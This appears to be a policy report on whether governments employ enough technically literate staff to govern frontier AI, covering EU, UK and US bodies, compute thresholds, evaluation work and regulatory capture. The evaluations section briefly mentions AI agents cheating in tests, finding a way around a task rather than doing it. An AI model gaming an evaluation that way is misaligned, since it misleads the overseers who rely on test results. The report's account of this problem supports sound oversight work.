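# The shortage of technically literate people in AI governance and policy

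## The government work that needs technical knowledge of AI

AI governance is the set of laws, agencies, agreements and standards that governments use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns frontier AI, the most capable general models of the day, which a handful of companies make. The European Union has the AI Act, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the act's rules for these models in August 2026. The United Kingdom and the United States each have a government body that tests models before companies release them. US state legislators introduced 1,346 AI bills in the first part of 2026, according to *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

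Governing AI depends on officials who understand what the models are and how companies train, test and change them. Whether governments employ enough such people is disputed. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that governments lack the technical tools their own rules presuppose and the people to apply them, but conceded that there was little empirical evidence on how well prepared governments are. They saw this need at every stage of policy: setting priorities, turning them into checkable requirements, and enforcing those requirements. The jobs involve four kinds of work: drafting laws, staffing regulators, running evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) and advising legislators.

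The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). National authorities named by the member states enforce the Act for most other AI systems within their borders, such as software that ranks job applicants. The rules for that software and other "high-risk" systems do not start until December 2027.

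Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it tests leading models before and after launch and informs policymakers about what it finds. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. According to NIST's page on the centre, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. Legislative staff work for individual members and committees. They read bills, write questions for hearings and advise their employers how to vote and why.

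### Three levels of skill

Suppose a company reports that its new model solved three of ten hacking exercises and concludes that the model is safe to release. An official with the first level of skill knows to ask who chose the exercises, whether the testers switched off the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests, and how many attempts the model got. An official at the second level can read the full test report and judge whether three out of ten, under those conditions, supports the conclusion. An official at the third level can write the exercises, connect the model to them, run the test and defend the result against the company's own engineers.

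Government recruiters don't use these labels, but the levels are easy to recognise in their job adverts. The AI Security Institute's 2026 adverts include *Research Engineer*, *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* and *Strategy Lead*. On the regulatory side, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for four profiles in a single enforcement team. The levels in the right-hand column follow from the duties and requirements that each employer lists.

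| Post | What the employer asks for | Level of skill |
|---|---|---|
| Paralegal, AI Office | Document and case management; knowledge of AI is a bonus | None required |
| Legal officer, AI Office | Experience in digital, competition or product safety law, and knowledge of the legal problems AI raises | Asking the right questions |
| Strategy lead, AISI | Grasping technical material quickly and turning it into accurate advice for ministers | Interpreting results |
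| Strategy and delivery adviser, AISI | Following what a study is doing and why, without being a researcher | Interpreting results |
| Technology specialist, AI Office | Building benchmarks, carrying out model evaluations, investigating infringements | Designing and running tests |
| Research engineer, AISI | Python programming, engineering experience and enough machine learning to understand recent papers | Designing and running tests |

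A regulator that cannot fill its engineering posts has a different problem from one whose lawyers cannot tell a good answer from an evasive one, and hiring for one gap does little to close the other.

### Drafting laws: which models does the law cover?

A law on frontier AI has to say which models it applies to, and it usually does so with a numerical threshold. Training a model takes a vast amount of arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so places extra duties on its provider, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives these examples together with a vetoed California bill that used a training cost of $100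 million. It explains that lawmakers settle for such proxies because the danger that worries them varies continuously and nobody can measure it directly, whereas a company can record compute and spending and an official can check them.

The drafter therefore needs to know how well training compute tracks capability. The weak point is inference, the computation a finished model uses each time it works on a request. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds that all of them count training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. Drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, the paper lists four ways a developer could reach frontier capability while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning an existing smaller model, reusing components of other models, expanding an existing model, or using an unusually large amount of inference, for instance by having the model reason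 longer or try a problem many times.

The paper illustrates the last method with a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in a model that compensates with repeated sampling and longer reasoning. The second model would be at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. These figures illustrate scale and don't describe a named product, but the mechanism has shown up in government testing. When researchers at the AI Security Institute raised the cap on how much compute AI agents could use during a test, both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress changed.

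A person can draft a rule that uses a compute threshold without having trained a model. The drafter needs to know that developers can increase a model's capability at more than one stage, and to ask how a company might reach the same capability without crossing the threshold. To set the threshold or decide when to revise it, the drafter needs somebody who can interpret the evidence on how capability grows with compute.

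Other definitions also require technical help. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a bill that would have to define "frontier model", "critical safety incident" and "material modification", among other terms. To define "material modification", someone must decide how much further work on a model makes it legally a different model. Drafters also depart from one another's definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the federal draft changes the definition of a critical safety incident found in recent state laws and adds a revenue threshold for frontier developers.

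### Staffing regulators: is the company's answer good enough?

In late August 2026 the AI Office used its new powers for the first time, sending formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.) One set of requests concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

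Writing such a request is mostly a lawyer's job. According to Mondaq, it must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information sought, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. Judging the reply takes technical knowledge. If a provider replies that outside testers examined the model and found no serious risk, the official has to work out whether the testers saw the version now on sale, whether they had enough access and time to find anything, and whether the risks they left untested matter. If the documents do not settle this, the Office can escalate to its own evaluation, which requires people at the third level of skill. The Office already recruits for this work, and a vacancy notice for its AI Safety Unit (European Commission, 2025) described the unit's work as developing testing protocols, assessing capabilities and risks, and dealing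 directly with providers on compliance.

An official who cannot judge a reply may put a dangerous product in the wrong category. Reuel and colleagues give an example from aviation. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator, did not fully grasp the risks of MCAS, the flight-control software implicated in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The software was classified as low-risk and so escaped closer scrutiny. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that limited resources and industry pressure also contributed, so the case does not isolate the effect of missing expertise. It does show that a regulator can employ engineers and still lack the particular knowledge a decision requires. Reuel and colleagues add that companies comply more readily when they believe the regulator would notice if they did not.

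### Running evaluations: what can the model really do?

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, compares AI testing with the work of the American road safety agency, which runs cars carrying crash-test dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets standards. Testing an AI model looks very different, partly because the score depends heavily on the tester. A car hits the wall at a set speed, but a model may fail a task because it is unable to do it or because the tester gave it a poor instruction or no tools.

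To test whether an unreleased model could help someone break into computer systems, evaluators first need the model, and often a version that will not refuse. In May 2026 the American centre, then called CAISI, reported that developers frequently supply it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. The evaluators then try to draw out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. An AISI advert on the job board Jobijoba describes how the institute's staff build the model into a larger system, give it tools for operating a computer, and call it repeatedly as it works. For tests that do not require the model to act in this way, they may refine the instructions or give it extra training. The evaluators must also decide how much compute to allow, for the reason AISI's experiments suggest, and check that the model did the task rather than finding a way around it. CAISI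 has published research on AI agents cheating in evaluations.

If evaluators fail to bring out everything a model can do, they miss a capability it has, and ministers hear that the model is safer than it is. If they don't notice that a model cheated, they credit it with a skill it may not have. These posts therefore need people who can program, follow current research and tell whether a poor result comes from a weak model or a weak test. Knowledge of other fields is useful too. Research engineers in AISI's Societal Impacts team also help run experiments in which people converse with AI systems, to study things like manipulation and trust, and the institute lists criminology and cognitive science among the useful specialisms.

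### Advising legislators: what should the member ask?

Legislative advisers often get vague requests. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff in AI policy, told Transformer that staff come to him saying, "Hey, my boss wants to do something on AI." Requests can also be very specific. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives released a nearly 270-page draft of the Great American AI Act, and a staffer in another office might have to explain in one page whether its definition of a frontier model would cover the right companies.

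A congressional staffer working on an AI bill will not run any tests, but according to Transformer she needs enough technical literacy to know which questions to ask, which answers to distrust and when a claim that sounds neutral carries a political position. If she knows that training compute is only one route to capability, she can put a useful question to the bill's sponsors in an afternoon. American staff need this literacy more than their counterparts elsewhere because, as Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute points out, the US system leaves the writing of laws to Congress, whereas in parliamentary systems civil servants play a larger part in developing policy.

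In Britain, AISI's strategy team does some of the same work, preparing ministers for parliamentary business. Applicants for the post of strategy lead must write a briefing of no more than two pages on a topical AI issue and then defend the judgements they made. They may use AI to write it if they can explain which model they used and what they asked it. The exercise tests whether applicants can explain a technical finding accurately to a reader with little time, which takes the second level of skill and considerable political sense.

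### Why outsiders cannot simply supply the knowledge

It would be easier to ask the people who already understand AI, but many of those who understand it best work for Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, the companies with the greatest stake in the rules. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which has plenty of chip experts and a commercial interest in the law on chip sales. An Nvidia engineer who briefs Congress may say nothing false, but she still chooses what to stress, and a listener without technical knowledge cannot tell what she left out.

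Nobody knows exactly how unevenly AI experts are distributed among companies, universities and government. Reuel and colleagues cite American graduation data in which more than 65% of new AI PhDs went to the private sector, over 25% to academia and under 1% to government. The data come from a survey published in 2017, before the present boom, and cover the whole field. The share in companies is probably higher among people with direct experience of frontier models, since companies build those models.

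Dependence on industry can also arise indirectly. Many AI rules leave the detail to technical standards, and the organisations that write standards rely mostly on contributions from the industry concerned. Reuel and colleagues think this is fairly harmless where everyone wants the same thing, such as devices that work together. It becomes risky once a standard determines what a developer must do to comply with the law, because a looser standard saves the developer money. The result is called regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery if the regulator steadily relies on one side's information.

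AISI's leadership includes people who previously led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but unlike advisers who still work for AI companies, they answer to a government department. The AI Office applies conflict-of-interest rules to its new posts. Working for a government does not guarantee independence, however. The Associated Press reported in November 2026, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others argue that the move could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

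### Who counts as technical

TechCongress, an American programme that has placed "technologists" in congressional offices as fixed-term fellows since 2015, has broadened its definition of the term. Its outreach manager, Aleena Khan, writes in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that the definition was easy in the first few years, when the programme looked for people with degrees or experience in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. As technology policy spread into housing, healthcare and public health, TechCongress began to take journalists, geneticists, public health researchers and economists. In 2025 it welcomed its first fellow in climate technology. For 2026 it piloted separate tracks for climate, digital service delivery, space and criminal justice, and it now looks for legal, scientific and programme experience as well as technical skill.

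Khan presents the change as a response to congressional offices' eagerness for people with such mixed backgrounds. Her essay is also meant to recruit applicants who might think themselves unqualified, so it naturally emphasizes how welcome they are. However, TechCongress has since chosen three focus areas: climate and energy, government innovation, and the funding and conduct of science. None of them is about AI models, though fellows may still work on AI.

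The European Commission defines its category just as broadly. Its "technology specialist" profile for the AI Office has ten sub-profiles, which cover specialists in chips and model security but also social scientists who design surveys, auditors, project managers, and experts in forecasting and game theory. An enforcement team may need all of these people. But the profile covers both an economist and an engineer who can find the flaw in a hacking test, and a geneticist counts as a technologist on Capitol Hill. Counting the people in either group therefore doesn't show how many of them could read a model evaluation, let alone run one.

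## What would count as a shortage

Counting the officials who can read a model evaluation would not settle whether there are too few, because people use "shortage" to mean several different things and labour economists have not agreed on a definition. *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines a shortage as a situation in which, over a sustained period, employers in some place want to hire more people than will take the job at the going wage and conditions. If employers want to hire 100 engineers at the current wage and 70 will accept, the shortage is 30.

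In an ordinary market that gap should close, because employers who cannot hire offer more money, more people apply, and some employers decide they can manage without the extra staff. The Cato Institute's *There Is No Labor Shortage* argues on these grounds that high wages do not amount to a shortage, since any employer willing to pay them can hire. It treats capped prices differently, and public bodies usually have a cap on what they can pay.

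Complaints about a lack of AI expertise in government can refer to four conditions. There may be too few people with the skills for government to hire enough of them at any wage. There may be enough people, but too few who will work for what government is allowed to pay. An agency may have plenty of willing candidates, but too few posts that it has both permission and money to fill. Or it may have hired enough experts but put them in jobs that don't use what they know, such as a machine learning engineer who spends most of their time on procurement forms.

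### A model with invented numbers

Let F be the number of funded posts and S the number of qualified people willing to work at the pay cap, the most the agency may pay. The agency can't fill more posts than it has money for, and it can't fill more than it finds takers for. So:

posts filled = the smaller of F and S

Let N be the number of technically literate people an agency needs. The gap is N minus the number of its staff who use their technical knowledge in their work. The table applies this to four imaginary agencies, using invented numbers.

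| What is wrong | Needed (N) | Qualified people at any wage | Willing at the pay cap (S) | Funded posts (F) | Posts filled | Staff using their knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few people | 100 | 40 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Pay cap too low | 100 | 500 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Too few posts | 100 | 500 | 150 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Knowledge unused | 100 | 500 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 40 |

Suppose four agencies each have 40 people doing technical work that needs 100, but for different reasons. The first faces a true scarcity of qualified people, so it can only wait for universities to train more, recruit abroad or find a way to do the job with fewer staff. The second has a low pay cap, and can solve its problem by raising the cap until 100 people are willing to come. The third has too few posts and needs a bigger budget. Raising pay without one would make its shortage worse, because a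 budget that covers 40 salaries of 100,000 covers only 32 at 125,000. The fourth already employs enough people with technical knowledge but has them doing other work, so it needs a manager who will move them, not more money or applicants.

An agency can have two of these problems at once. For example, it might need 100 people, have funding for 60 posts, and find only 50 people willing to work at its pay cap. Funding another 40 posts would not lead to any more hires, because the number of willing people is the binding constraint, the factor that limits hiring. Raising the pay cap until 90 people were willing would fill only ten more posts, because only 60 are funded. The agency would have to do both to hire 90 people.

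An economist would count only some of these cases as shortages. The agencies with a low pay cap or too few candidates have vacancies they cannot fill, which fits the definition that Barnow and colleagues use. The agency with 40 posts has no vacancies, and its labour market is in balance. For this case Barnow and colleagues borrow a term from the economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron, a "social demand shortage", in which the market supplies fewer workers than society would like. Where officials are in the wrong jobs, the labour market is not the cause. An agency can therefore fill every post and still be far short of the people it needs.

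The model treats people as either qualified or not, which is too crude for work that calls for three levels of skill. An agency would have to run the model separately for engineers and for policy advisers. N, the number of people a job needs, is the weaker number because nobody can observe it and it depends on how much government ought to do. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues that courts applying general law on fraud, injury and contract can handle most of the problems AI raises, and that new technology-specific rules usually do more harm than good. Anyone who accepts that will put N low, and may see no shortage where a supporter of the AI Act sees a large one.

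### Little evidence of a general AI skills gap

*The U.S. AI Workforce: Labor Market Dynamics*, by Diana Gehlhaus and Ilya Rahkovsky, provides evidence on the American labour market as a whole. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published it in April 2021. Tech Brew's *AI Hiring Is Hard, but That Doesn’t Mean There’s a Skills Gap* (2021) summarised it as finding little evidence of a massive, urgent gap.

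Gehlhaus and Rahkovsky reasoned that when demand for workers exceeds supply, employment and wages should both rise unusually fast. They looked for this pattern in five key occupations between 2015 and 2019. The study defined the AI workforce as 54 occupations whose skills are used to design, develop and deploy AI systems. According to Murdick's *The U.S. AI Workforce*, it drew on Census Bureau survey data on employment, official projections for each occupation, and job adverts and profiles from Burning Glass and LinkedIn.

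In *The reality of America's AI talent shortages*, published in The Hill, Gehlhaus reported that demand for computer and information research scientists probably exceeded supply, because their employment and pay had grown strongly and the job takes years of advanced training to enter. Universities seemed to be responding appropriately to demand for software developers and data scientists, with more than 200,000 additional graduates in computer science and engineering between 2015 and 2018. She found no evidence of a shortage of project managers or user experience designers.

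"Little evidence" is the journalists' phrase. The researchers were more careful, and CSET's own summary says that they do not directly state that shortages exist, only that some groups are more likely than others to face one. In an October 2021 follow-up, *U.S. AI Workforce*, Gehlhaus, Koslosky and colleagues did not claim a "blanket" shortage but thought gaps were likely in particular occupations. The ten companies they interviewed had the most trouble recruiting top researchers with PhDs and little trouble recruiting software developers, except "exceptional" ones. A separate CSET report, *US AI Workforce*, had stated flatly that the United States has a shortage of AI talent, citing signs of a tight market. Barnow and colleagues point out that no precise line separates a tight market from a shortage, so similar indicators can support either conclusion.

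The finding does not apply well to government specialists in frontier AI. The 54 occupations covered 14 million people in 2019, including sales engineers and purchasing agents. CSET has since adopted a much narrower definition. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) trained a classifier to pick out job adverts for people who build AI systems. They estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States did such work in March 2026, compared with nearly 28 million under the old definition. Their estimate assumes that AI's share of the adverts in an occupation matches its share of the people employed, which nobody has tested directly for AI jobs. Even the smaller figure includes data engineers at any company that builds AI, and it does not measure how many people could test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

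The 2021 study's data also end in 2019, before today's frontier models existed, and it examines whether employers as a whole can find workers. A single employer with a pay cap can fail to find them even in a well-supplied market. Gehlhaus distinguished a true skills shortage from a "local" one, which an organisation can cause through below-average pay, poor hiring practices or limited prospects of promotion. The complaints about government hiring fit that description far better than they fit a national shortage. Her one exception, research scientists, is also the occupation closest to the people who design evaluations. IFP's *High-Skilled Immigration*, which recommends easier immigration for such workers, also finds that, among the main technical AI jobs, the evidence of a persistent shortage is strongest for research scientists.

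The study is more useful for roles that need less technical skill. A legal officer or a strategy adviser doesn't need a doctorate in machine learning, and the economist David Autor told Tech Brew that most AI tools, unlike surgery or nuclear engineering, do not take years of training to master. If he is right, governments could teach many of the lawyers and analysts they already employ to question a technical claim. A shortage that would persist at any wage is plausible only among people who design and run frontier tests.

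### Why governments might be short anyway

Governments could be short of specialists even in a country that has plenty, and the simplest reason is the pay cap. If the rules hold a salary below what others offer, a government cannot end the shortage in the usual way, by raising pay. *How and Why Government, Universities, and Industry Create Domestic Labor Shortages* claims that long-term shortages arise only when employers or public agencies interfere with wages. Barnow and colleagues saw something like this in American home care, where government rules on what public health insurance would reimburse often made it hard to recruit and keep workers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the AI Office as probably understaffed and its salaries as uncompetitive.

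But some people will accept a lower salary to examine an unreleased model or help write the rules for it, and a government needs only a tiny fraction of half a million AI developers. *Regulating AI Agents* credits the AI Office with early success in recruiting. A large pay gap therefore doesn't prove that S is smaller than F. The test is whether posts at the capped salary stay empty or are filled only by weaker candidates.

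Slow hiring can leave posts empty even when pay is adequate. If an agency creates 40 posts a year and takes six months to fill each one, about 20 will be vacant at any moment, however many good candidates there are. Candidates with other offers are also the most likely to give up waiting, so delay can lower the quality of those who remain. *Regulating AI Agents* attributes part of the AI Office's difficulty to the European Commission's rigid employment rules. American employers had a related problem in the 1950s, when they complained that they could not find engineers. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, modelled this as a "dynamic" shortage, which lasts while demand keeps growing faster than the market adjusts.

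A sceptic could argue that a delay is not a shortage, because the agency fills its 20 vacancies once it stops expanding. Part of the wait also comes from security vetting and checks for conflicts of interest, which a testing body should want. Barnow and colleagues ask how long vacancies must last before they amount to a shortage, but leave the question open. For AI, the answer depends on whether the agency can postpone the work. A regulator may be able to send its request for information a few months later, but a company will not necessarily delay releasing a model until the government has hired someone to test it.

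Another argument is that each office has reason to train fewer people than would be worthwhile for the public as a whole. A ministry that teaches a lawyer to read evaluations pays the whole cost, but if she then moves to another ministry or a company, her new employer benefits. Funding for posts has a similar problem, because everyone gains a little from well-enforced rules but hardly anyone gains enough to campaign for the enforcers' salaries.

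This explains why a market would supply too few such people, but it is less clear why a government would. The same reasoning applies to food inspectors and judges, and governments use taxes to employ them because private employers won't. An official who leaves for a newspaper or a charity may also keep improving policy from outside. The argument gives a reason to suspect that N exceeds F, but no estimate of the difference.

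### Dependence on industry information

Companies' knowledge of their own products can both cause and hide a shortage of government expertise. As long as companies supply free analysis, an agency can keep issuing rules without its own specialists, and no backlog or vacancies appear. The shortage makes the content of the rules worse, but only someone with independent knowledge would notice.

Dickinson describes how this leads to regulatory capture. When officials turn to the large companies for expertise, the companies recommend their own internal practices as the standard, and competitors with different designs or less money then struggle to comply. Dickinson builds on George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries tend to acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit, and on Mancur Olson's 1965 explanation of why the public rarely stops them. Olson argued that each voter has much less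 at stake in a rule than a company does, so only the company organises.

Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy law. A property developer was funding a ballot initiative for strong privacy rights, and legislators hurriedly passed their own law to head it off. By his account, they relied partly on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders, which softened the requirements, and large firms could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. The legislators were also racing a deadline, so the episode doesn't show how much a lack of expertise contributed to the result.

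Forcing companies to disclose more may not be enough. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an overseer may be unable to process what companies disclose. The paper uses Collins and Evans's distinction between "interactional" expertise, enough to talk credibly with specialists, and "contributory" expertise, enough to do the work oneself. It argues that AI regulators rely on interactional expertise, which begins to fail as systems become more capable and their workings harder to see.

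The theory of capture through information is better developed than the evidence for it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested one route, the written comments that US agencies invite on possible rules. The researchers used language models to extract citations from 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. Among comments of equal length, they found that businesses offered less evidence than other commenters, while universities, public bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. They concluded that public comments alone provide little evidence of information capture. But counting citations misses what companies say in private meetings or know and do not publish, which is where Dickinson thinks their advantage lies. Tran and colleagues also cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning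 that a rule matching an industry's wishes does not by itself prove capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that regulators find it hard not to defer to firms, but observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors.

Hiring experts may not end governments' dependence on AI companies. Dickinson argues that even capable officials lack knowledge that exists only inside a firm, such as how its engineers adjust a system after release and what trade-offs they make. *Both eyes open* (2023) adds that the people qualified to regulate an industry often have the qualifications and contacts to work in it, so recruiting experts can itself lead to collusion. Dickinson's objection applies less to testing than to the rest of a regulator's work, because an agency that runs its own evaluation produces information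 that the company did not choose, though it still relies on the company for access to the model. Delegating oversight would not remove the need for expert staff either. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies, but concedes that governments would need more in-house expertise to supervise those regulators.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

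Barnow and colleagues regard a rise in the number and duration of job vacancies as the best sign of a shortage. The United States does not collect these figures for most occupations, and its official categories are so broad that one covers all computer programmers. Interviews are imprecise, and both employers and workers have a stake in the answers. Employers complain of shortages, while workers reply that employers use them badly. Other sources each provide only some of the numbers in the model.

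| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Staff counts and budgets | How many posts an agency has filled and, in some cases, funded | How many people the job needs, or whether staff use their knowledge |
| Audits and hiring records | Which posts stay empty, for how long, and whether better pay fills them | Needs for which nobody ever funded a post |
| Fellowship results | Whether specialists will take a placement and then stay in public service | The counterfactual effect, without a comparison with similar people who did not take part |
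| History of advisory bodies | What legislators gained or lost when a body opened or closed | Whether the same design would suit frontier AI |
| Legal texts | Which technical tasks the law requires | Whether anyone carries them out, or how many people they take |
| Surveys and interviews | Why people refuse or leave government jobs, and whether staff feel wasted | The size of the gap |
| Comparison of two agencies | Which pay and hiring rules go with better staffing | Which of the differences between them is the cause |
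| Theoretical argument | Why a gap might arise and persist | Whether there is one, or how large it is |

When good vacancy data aren't available, Barnow and colleagues look at what employers do. An employer that is short of workers should advertise more widely, lower its minimum requirements, contract work out or raise pay. They tested four occupations reputed to have shortages, including pharmacists and special education teachers, and found no current shortage in any of them, though they did so during a severe recession. The test needs adjusting for government, where an agency may be short of people but forbidden to raise pay, or may contract work out despite having plenty of applicants because it isn't allowed to create posts.

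## Staff and budgets of the bodies that oversee frontier models

The European Commission's AI Office has about 145 staff, 38 of them in the unit that oversees the most capable models, a Commission official told Soares in July 2026 (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Britain's AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The American centre, CAISI, has about $15 million to spend this year and less than a third as many staff as AISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

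| Body | Date of figures | Staff | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, all six units | Staff July 2026, money 2025 | About 145 | €46.5 million | Soares; Transformer |
| AI Office, AI safety unit | July 2026 | 38 | No separate figure | Soares |
| AI Office, regulation and compliance unit | July 2026 | 34 | No separate figure | Soares |
| AISI | Staff August 2025, money 2026 | About 250, of whom about 90 technical | Roughly $80–90 million a year, estimated from its ratio to CAISSI's budget | Transformer; ABC News |
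| CAISSI | 2026 | Probably under 85, estimated from AISI's staff | $10 million a year from Congress, plus $5 million a year from a loan | Transformer |

The British figures come from journalists rather than AISI's own accounts, and the staff count is almost a year older than the European one. AISI had been growing quickly. In an article for European Business Review, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, put its staff at over 150 in December 2024. If AISI has kept growing, the table's estimate of CAISSI's staff could be too low.

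The AI Office's €46.5 million is also hard to compare with the other budgets. Transformer, using figures from the Center for Future Generations, contrasts it with AISI's initial £100 million, which was not an annual budget.

A body's budget is a poor guide to its staff numbers. AISI has $85 million for 250 people, or about $340,000 per employee, which is roughly twice the top salary that *Regulating AI Agents* reports for AISI's senior technical posts. Much of the money must therefore pay for other things, presumably computing, equipment and outside research.

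### What the AI Office's figures count

Reports in the summer of 2026 put the number of officials supervising the most capable models at between 35 and 38, and the European Commission had earlier said "over 40". Nearly all these figures describe the same unit. *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article on tportal that draws on Politico, identifies it as unit A3 and gives it 37 officials. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36, and the official who spoke to Soares said 38. The Commission's figure came from Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, who told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández).

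A team this small can easily gain or lose a few people in a few months. For example, Wout Schellaert, who had worked on safety evaluations for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined the unit in early 2025 and has since left. The sources may also count temporary staff differently. The best figure is 38, because it is recent and comes directly from the Commission.

It is less clear whom the figure of 35 covers. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, which has urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that "only about 35 people work on enforcement". She may have been rounding the size of the safety unit, but the 34 people in the regulation and compliance unit also work on enforcement. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives the two units a combined staff of 71, one fewer than the sum of Soares's figures.

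About 72 of the Office's 145 staff enforce the AI Act, and about 38 of them work on the dangers of the most capable models. The remaining 73 staff work in units such as "Excellence in AI and Robotics" and "AI for Societal Good", so quoting 145 as the size of Europe's AI regulator overstates it by a factor of two. AI Founders' Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) understates it by treating 36 officials as the enforcement team for all of Europe, which leaves out the regulation and compliance unit and every national authority.

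A second figure of 38, the number of extra posts the Commission has proposed for the Office, has added to the confusion. These posts are subject to the EU's 2027 budget procedure. AP's July report that the EU was expanding the Office with "an additional 38 people" almost certainly referred to them, although they had not yet been funded. Politis puts the same expansion at about 40 posts, spread across the two enforcement units during 2027. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had earlier planned a larger increase of 53.

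Voss counted about 85 staff at the Office in December 2024, of whom about 30 worked on the AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* gives 125 for late 2025, against a goal of 140. The Office has since passed that goal, and the remaining complaint is that the goal was too low. Specialist posts can still be empty when the total is high, and the safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026.

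### What the Office has to do with these people

Companies that make general-purpose models had to follow the AI Act's rules for a year before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the new powers as a sequence of increasingly intrusive steps.

The Office first requests documents and can then evaluate the model itself. It can also start an evaluation after a formal alert from its panel of independent scientists, and it can appoint experts from the panel to do the work. It can demand access to the model through the interface that customers use or by other technical means, including the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict sales in the EU or withdraw the model. Before evaluating a model or requiring such measures, the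 Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to address a risk during these talks, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. According to Mondaq, this limit applies to companies that ignore a request for information or obstruct an evaluation, as well as to those that break the substantive rules.

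The Office's other duties have grown at the same time. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to the Act, made the Office responsible for AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can interview people and inspect premises when investigating these systems. It also receives complaints from citizens, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models. These are hard to plan for because the Office cannot control their number or timing.

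Sources give two dates for the first formal requests for information, 24 August and 29 August 2026. The later date has more support because both Mondaq and Forkast give it, but Forkast is a weaker source and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as recipients although the Commission has not published a list. The 29th was also a Saturday, an odd day to send formal requests, while the 24th was a Monday. The Office may have sent the requests early in the week, with reports appearing at the end of it. On either date, the Office used its new power within four weeks of receiving it.

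Handling the answers to information requests takes far more people than sending the requests. The Office requested information about training data from more than 30 companies. If the regulation and compliance unit handles the replies, it has roughly one official per company, and it also has to enforce the rest of the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the exact division of work between the two units is unclear, at least for AI agents. By October the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

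### Staff per company

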